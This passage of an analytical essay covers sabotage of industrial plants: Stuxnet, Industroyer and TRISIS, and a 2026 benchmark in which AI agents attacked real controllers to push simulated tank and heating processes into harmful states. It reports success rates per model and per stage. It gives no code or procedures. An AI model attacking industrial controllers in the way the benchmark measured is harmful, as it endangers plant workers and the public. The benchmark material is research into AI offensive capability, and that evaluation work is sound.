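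Planning all this takes process knowledge, and the plan may contain mistakes that only a trial would reveal. But a trial on the victim's plant can trigger its protections, so attackers who want lasting damage need to practise somewhere else.

### Practice on real centrifuges

The centrifuges at Natanz broke so often that Iran had designed the plant to tolerate failures. A protection system cut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate, and staff could replace it while the others kept running. Stuxnet's makers were therefore trying to damage a plant that already survived frequent breakdowns.

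Langner found two separate attacks in the code. The earlier and far more complex one took over the protection system. It depended on so many details of the plant that a small oversight or a change in the layout could have made it useless. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, and Langner thinks the attackers must have expected such a change. He also doubts that they could have learned enough about the plant from its network traffic and computer files, and suspects that they drew on people who had sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment before.

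Langner infers that the attackers tested Stuxnet on a working group of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty machines would have reacted differently. *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011), a *New York Times* article republished in The Hindu, had already cited unnamed intelligence and military experts who said Israel ran centrifuges nearly identical to Iran's at its Dimona nuclear complex and tested Stuxnet there. Langner reached his conclusion from the code, but he wrote almost three years after the article, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. If they are right, Symantec's estimate of five to ten developers leaves out the test centrifuges, the part of the project that the fewest groups could obtain.

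Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. He gives no breakdown, so this is only an expert's guess, but the code shows how much the makers cared about disguise. During the earlier attack, operators saw a recording of normal readings. The attack also avoided breaking many centrifuges at once. Langner believes it was meant to shorten their lives, so that the failures would look like the plant's usual trouble.

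Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back by two years, and that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have delayed it any longer. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve. How long damage lasts depends partly on the victim's stock of spare parts, which an attacker cannot change by writing better code.

### How Industroyer and TRISIS failed

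According to Dragos' *Stuxnet to CRASHOVERRIDE to TRISIS*, the makers of Industroyer and TRISIS also wanted to do more than cause a shutdown. In both cases, the attackers could send commands to their chosen equipment but failed when they tried to interfere with its protections.

The attackers who caused the 2016 blackout in Kyiv probably also meant to damage the utility's equipment. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports a 2019 reassessment by Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos. Slowik concluded that the attackers had meant to disable protective relays before the utility restored power, leaving its transmission equipment exposed to a surge. If equipment had been damaged, the outage could have lasted for months. But the tool meant to disable the relays contained programming errors, and the relays kept working. The attackers also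 reached fewer of the utility's control systems than they had intended.

The cruder 2015 attack caused outages of up to six hours, longer than Industroyer's. In *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), Slowik called Industroyer's direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what the malware could have done.

Slowik inferred the plan from the order of the attackers' steps, and nobody outside the group has seen its instructions. He also says that disabling the relays might not have led to damage, because transmission networks have other safeguards. It is well established that the attack on the relays failed. A trial on the same type of relay would probably have exposed the errors, but it is not known whether the attackers ran one.

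TRISIS failed twice. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reports that on 2 June 2017 the malware accidentally shut down one safety controller and halted the refinery. The manufacturer's engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week. The attackers kept their access and continued testing for another two months. On 4 August, six safety controllers shut the process down. Each had redundant processors that checked one another's programs, and the shutdown happened because that check failed.

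E&E News reported in 2019 that the control room staff had noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. But after this second shutdown, the engineers searched more widely and found the malware.

Dan Scali, who led FireEye's investigation, told Insurance Journal (2017) that the attackers had probably been probing the system to learn how it worked. They had apparently tested the malware before using it on the live plant, and E&E News reports that they had tailored it to the exact model and software version of the refinery's controllers. Their preparation evidently missed something that mattered once the controllers were protecting a real process.

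Investigators feared an explosion or a release of toxic gas. For either to happen, the refinery would have had to enter a dangerous state while the safety system was disabled. The attackers had also reached the ordinary control system, but there is no public evidence that they knew how to use it to create that state.

The refinery lost ten days of operation in August. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks too low for a complete shutdown because the company's sales exceeded $9 billion a year, or about $25 million a day. E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the difference. The refinery recovered, and the attackers lost an operation that had taken them months or years to prepare.

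### Attackers who do not hide

If disguise accounted for more than half of Stuxnet's cost, attackers who don't mind being noticed could spend far less. This is part of Langner's argument that similar attacks do not require a state's resources. He accepts that Stuxnet did require them, for intelligence, infiltration and above all testing, but he expects imitators to choose easier targets. Power stations, substations and chemical plants use standard products from a handful of suppliers, so an engineer who knows one site can apply most of that knowledge at another. Attackers could strike many sites at once and accept some failures. Langner thinks that attacking one substation would achieve almost nothing, but that attacking several at once could bring down a grid.

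Critics can answer that cruder attacks tend to cause shorter outages, from which the victim recovers. Cary and Cebul argue that because plants differ, attacks that work on many of them may only cause disruption. Concealment protected Stuxnet's makers from blame, but it also gave the sabotage months to work. Attackers who are noticed on the first day have to do all their damage at once, and they have to overcome protections that engineers designed for sudden emergencies.

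The record so far favours the critics on lasting damage. The outages in Ukraine lasted hours and the refinery's lasted days. Langner's estimate also supports his case less than it appears to, because an attacker who halved the cost of Stuxnet would still have to pay for the spies and the test centrifuges.

But Langner's grid scenario does not depend on breaking anything, because a blackout across a whole region could do great harm even if every transformer survived. None of the five attacks caused such a blackout, and Langner admitted in 2013 that he could not explain why America's adversaries had not tried to cause one. His argument is persuasive for widespread disruption by a capable group without state backing, but much weaker for the slow destruction of particular machines.

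### The forecast of 2020

When Cary and Cebul predicted that machine learning would help strong attackers and not weak ones, they were mainly thinking of rehearsal on a model trained with a plant's stolen data. Researchers had already built a similar model of a small experimental water treatment plant. They searched it for harmful combinations of settings and found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow. The attacks also worked on the real plant, although the experiment did not include mechanical protections that might have prevented damage.

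Machine learning might also make attacks easier to conceal. Cary and Cebul describe a 2017 experiment in which a model produced false sensor readings that misled a controller without setting off the intrusion alarm. But the method could affect only the equipment under one controller, and a more sensitive alarm might have detected changes large enough to cause harm.

Cary and Cebul argued that weak attackers could not use these advances, because somebody still had to steal the data, write code for proprietary protocols and place it correctly in the network. Building the model required further expertise. They added that strong attackers might attack more often if they failed less often.

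Part of this reasoning is now out of date. CritBench showed that general-purpose models can operate digital substation equipment, so the attacker no longer has to supply all the programming skill. Cary and Cebul also wrote about models trained on a single plant's data. They did not consider an AI agent that could connect to an unfamiliar controller, change something, observe the result and try again.

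### AI agents against a simulated plant

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents in August in a hardware-in-the-loop setup, where real controllers run a simulated physical process. The test covered every combination of four commercial controllers and four processes involving tanks and heating. Five models each attacked every combination three times, for 240 runs in total.

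Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful state to bring about and a limited set of live readings. It did not receive the controller's program or a list of which stored values controlled which equipment. It had up to an hour and 100 actions, and had to hold the harmful state for 30 seconds to succeed. The researchers checked beforehand that each process stayed stable if left alone and that the harmful state was reachable. They scored the runs from independent records of the controller and the process, so an agent's own claim of success did not count.

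| Stage reached | Runs | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 240 | – |
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 | 49 |
| Changed a value relevant to the process | 137 | 5 |
| Disturbed the process for at least 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Sustained the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

Of all the runs, 31.3% succeeded. Most of the failures fell into two groups. In 98 runs, the agent never read any data because it could not communicate properly with the controller. In another 62, it changed something relevant but could not maintain the harmful state. Agents that could read data almost always managed to change something too, so there was little additional protection against making changes.

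Those 62 runs show the difference between controlling a process and damaging it. The agents could issue commands that affected the process, but the control program counteracted them, a protection activated, or the agents could not get several conditions right at once. The agents had the most trouble with a process of four connected tanks, where raising the level in one tank disturbed the others.

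Success rates varied widely between the models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four succeeded in between 5 and 15 each. GPT 5.5 made a relevant change in 40 runs and sustained the harmful state in 38 of them. The other models together made a relevant change in 97 runs and sustained the harmful state in 37. The simulated process was therefore hardly a barrier for GPT 5.5 once the model could communicate properly with the controller. GPT 5.5 was still not fully reliable, since it succeeded in all three attempts for only 9 of the 16 combinations of controller and process.

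Agents succeeded more often when they had better information about the process. The researchers took 90 runs from combinations where agents had always been able to read data, and repeated them with more detailed readings of the process and its control system. Among the runs in which an agent made a relevant change, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. The agents were no better at finding the controller or reading from it, so the gain came from understanding what their changes did. This supports Cary and Cebul's advice to guard a plant's operating data, and suggests that process knowledge still matters despite AI.

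Zhou and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge of a target slows agents down but doesn't stop them, because the agents can recover much of that knowledge by experimenting. This holds for the laboratory, where experiments were safe and no operator was watching. GPT 5.5's successful runs typically took 38 actions. On a working plant, any of those might trip a protection system or alert the staff, as the makers of TRISIS discovered.

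The test was easier than a real attack in other ways too. The agents started with access to the controller, which real intruders may spend months trying to get. Each simulated plant had a single controller, so the agents had no separate safety controller to defeat. No equipment in the simulation could break, and overfilling a real tank for 30 seconds may do no harm. The result is strong evidence that agents can disturb a process and hold it in a bad state, but only weak evidence that they can destroy equipment.

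In other respects, the test probably understates what attackers could do now. The agents worked without human help or plant documents, and the researchers counted refusals as failures. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have since been released. The gap between GPT 5.5 and the other models tested suggests that success can rise quickly as models improve.

PLCBench therefore weakens the 2020 forecast without refuting it. An unskilled person with access to an exposed controller could now give an AI agent work that Cary and Cebul thought would still need an expert. But no people took part in the test, so it did not measure how much an agent would help a novice or an expert. Experts probably still have the advantage in causing lasting damage, because they are more likely to have the stolen data and spare equipment needed to build a realistic copy of the plant. Without a copy to practice on,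 a novice's agent would have to make its mistakes on the plant itself.
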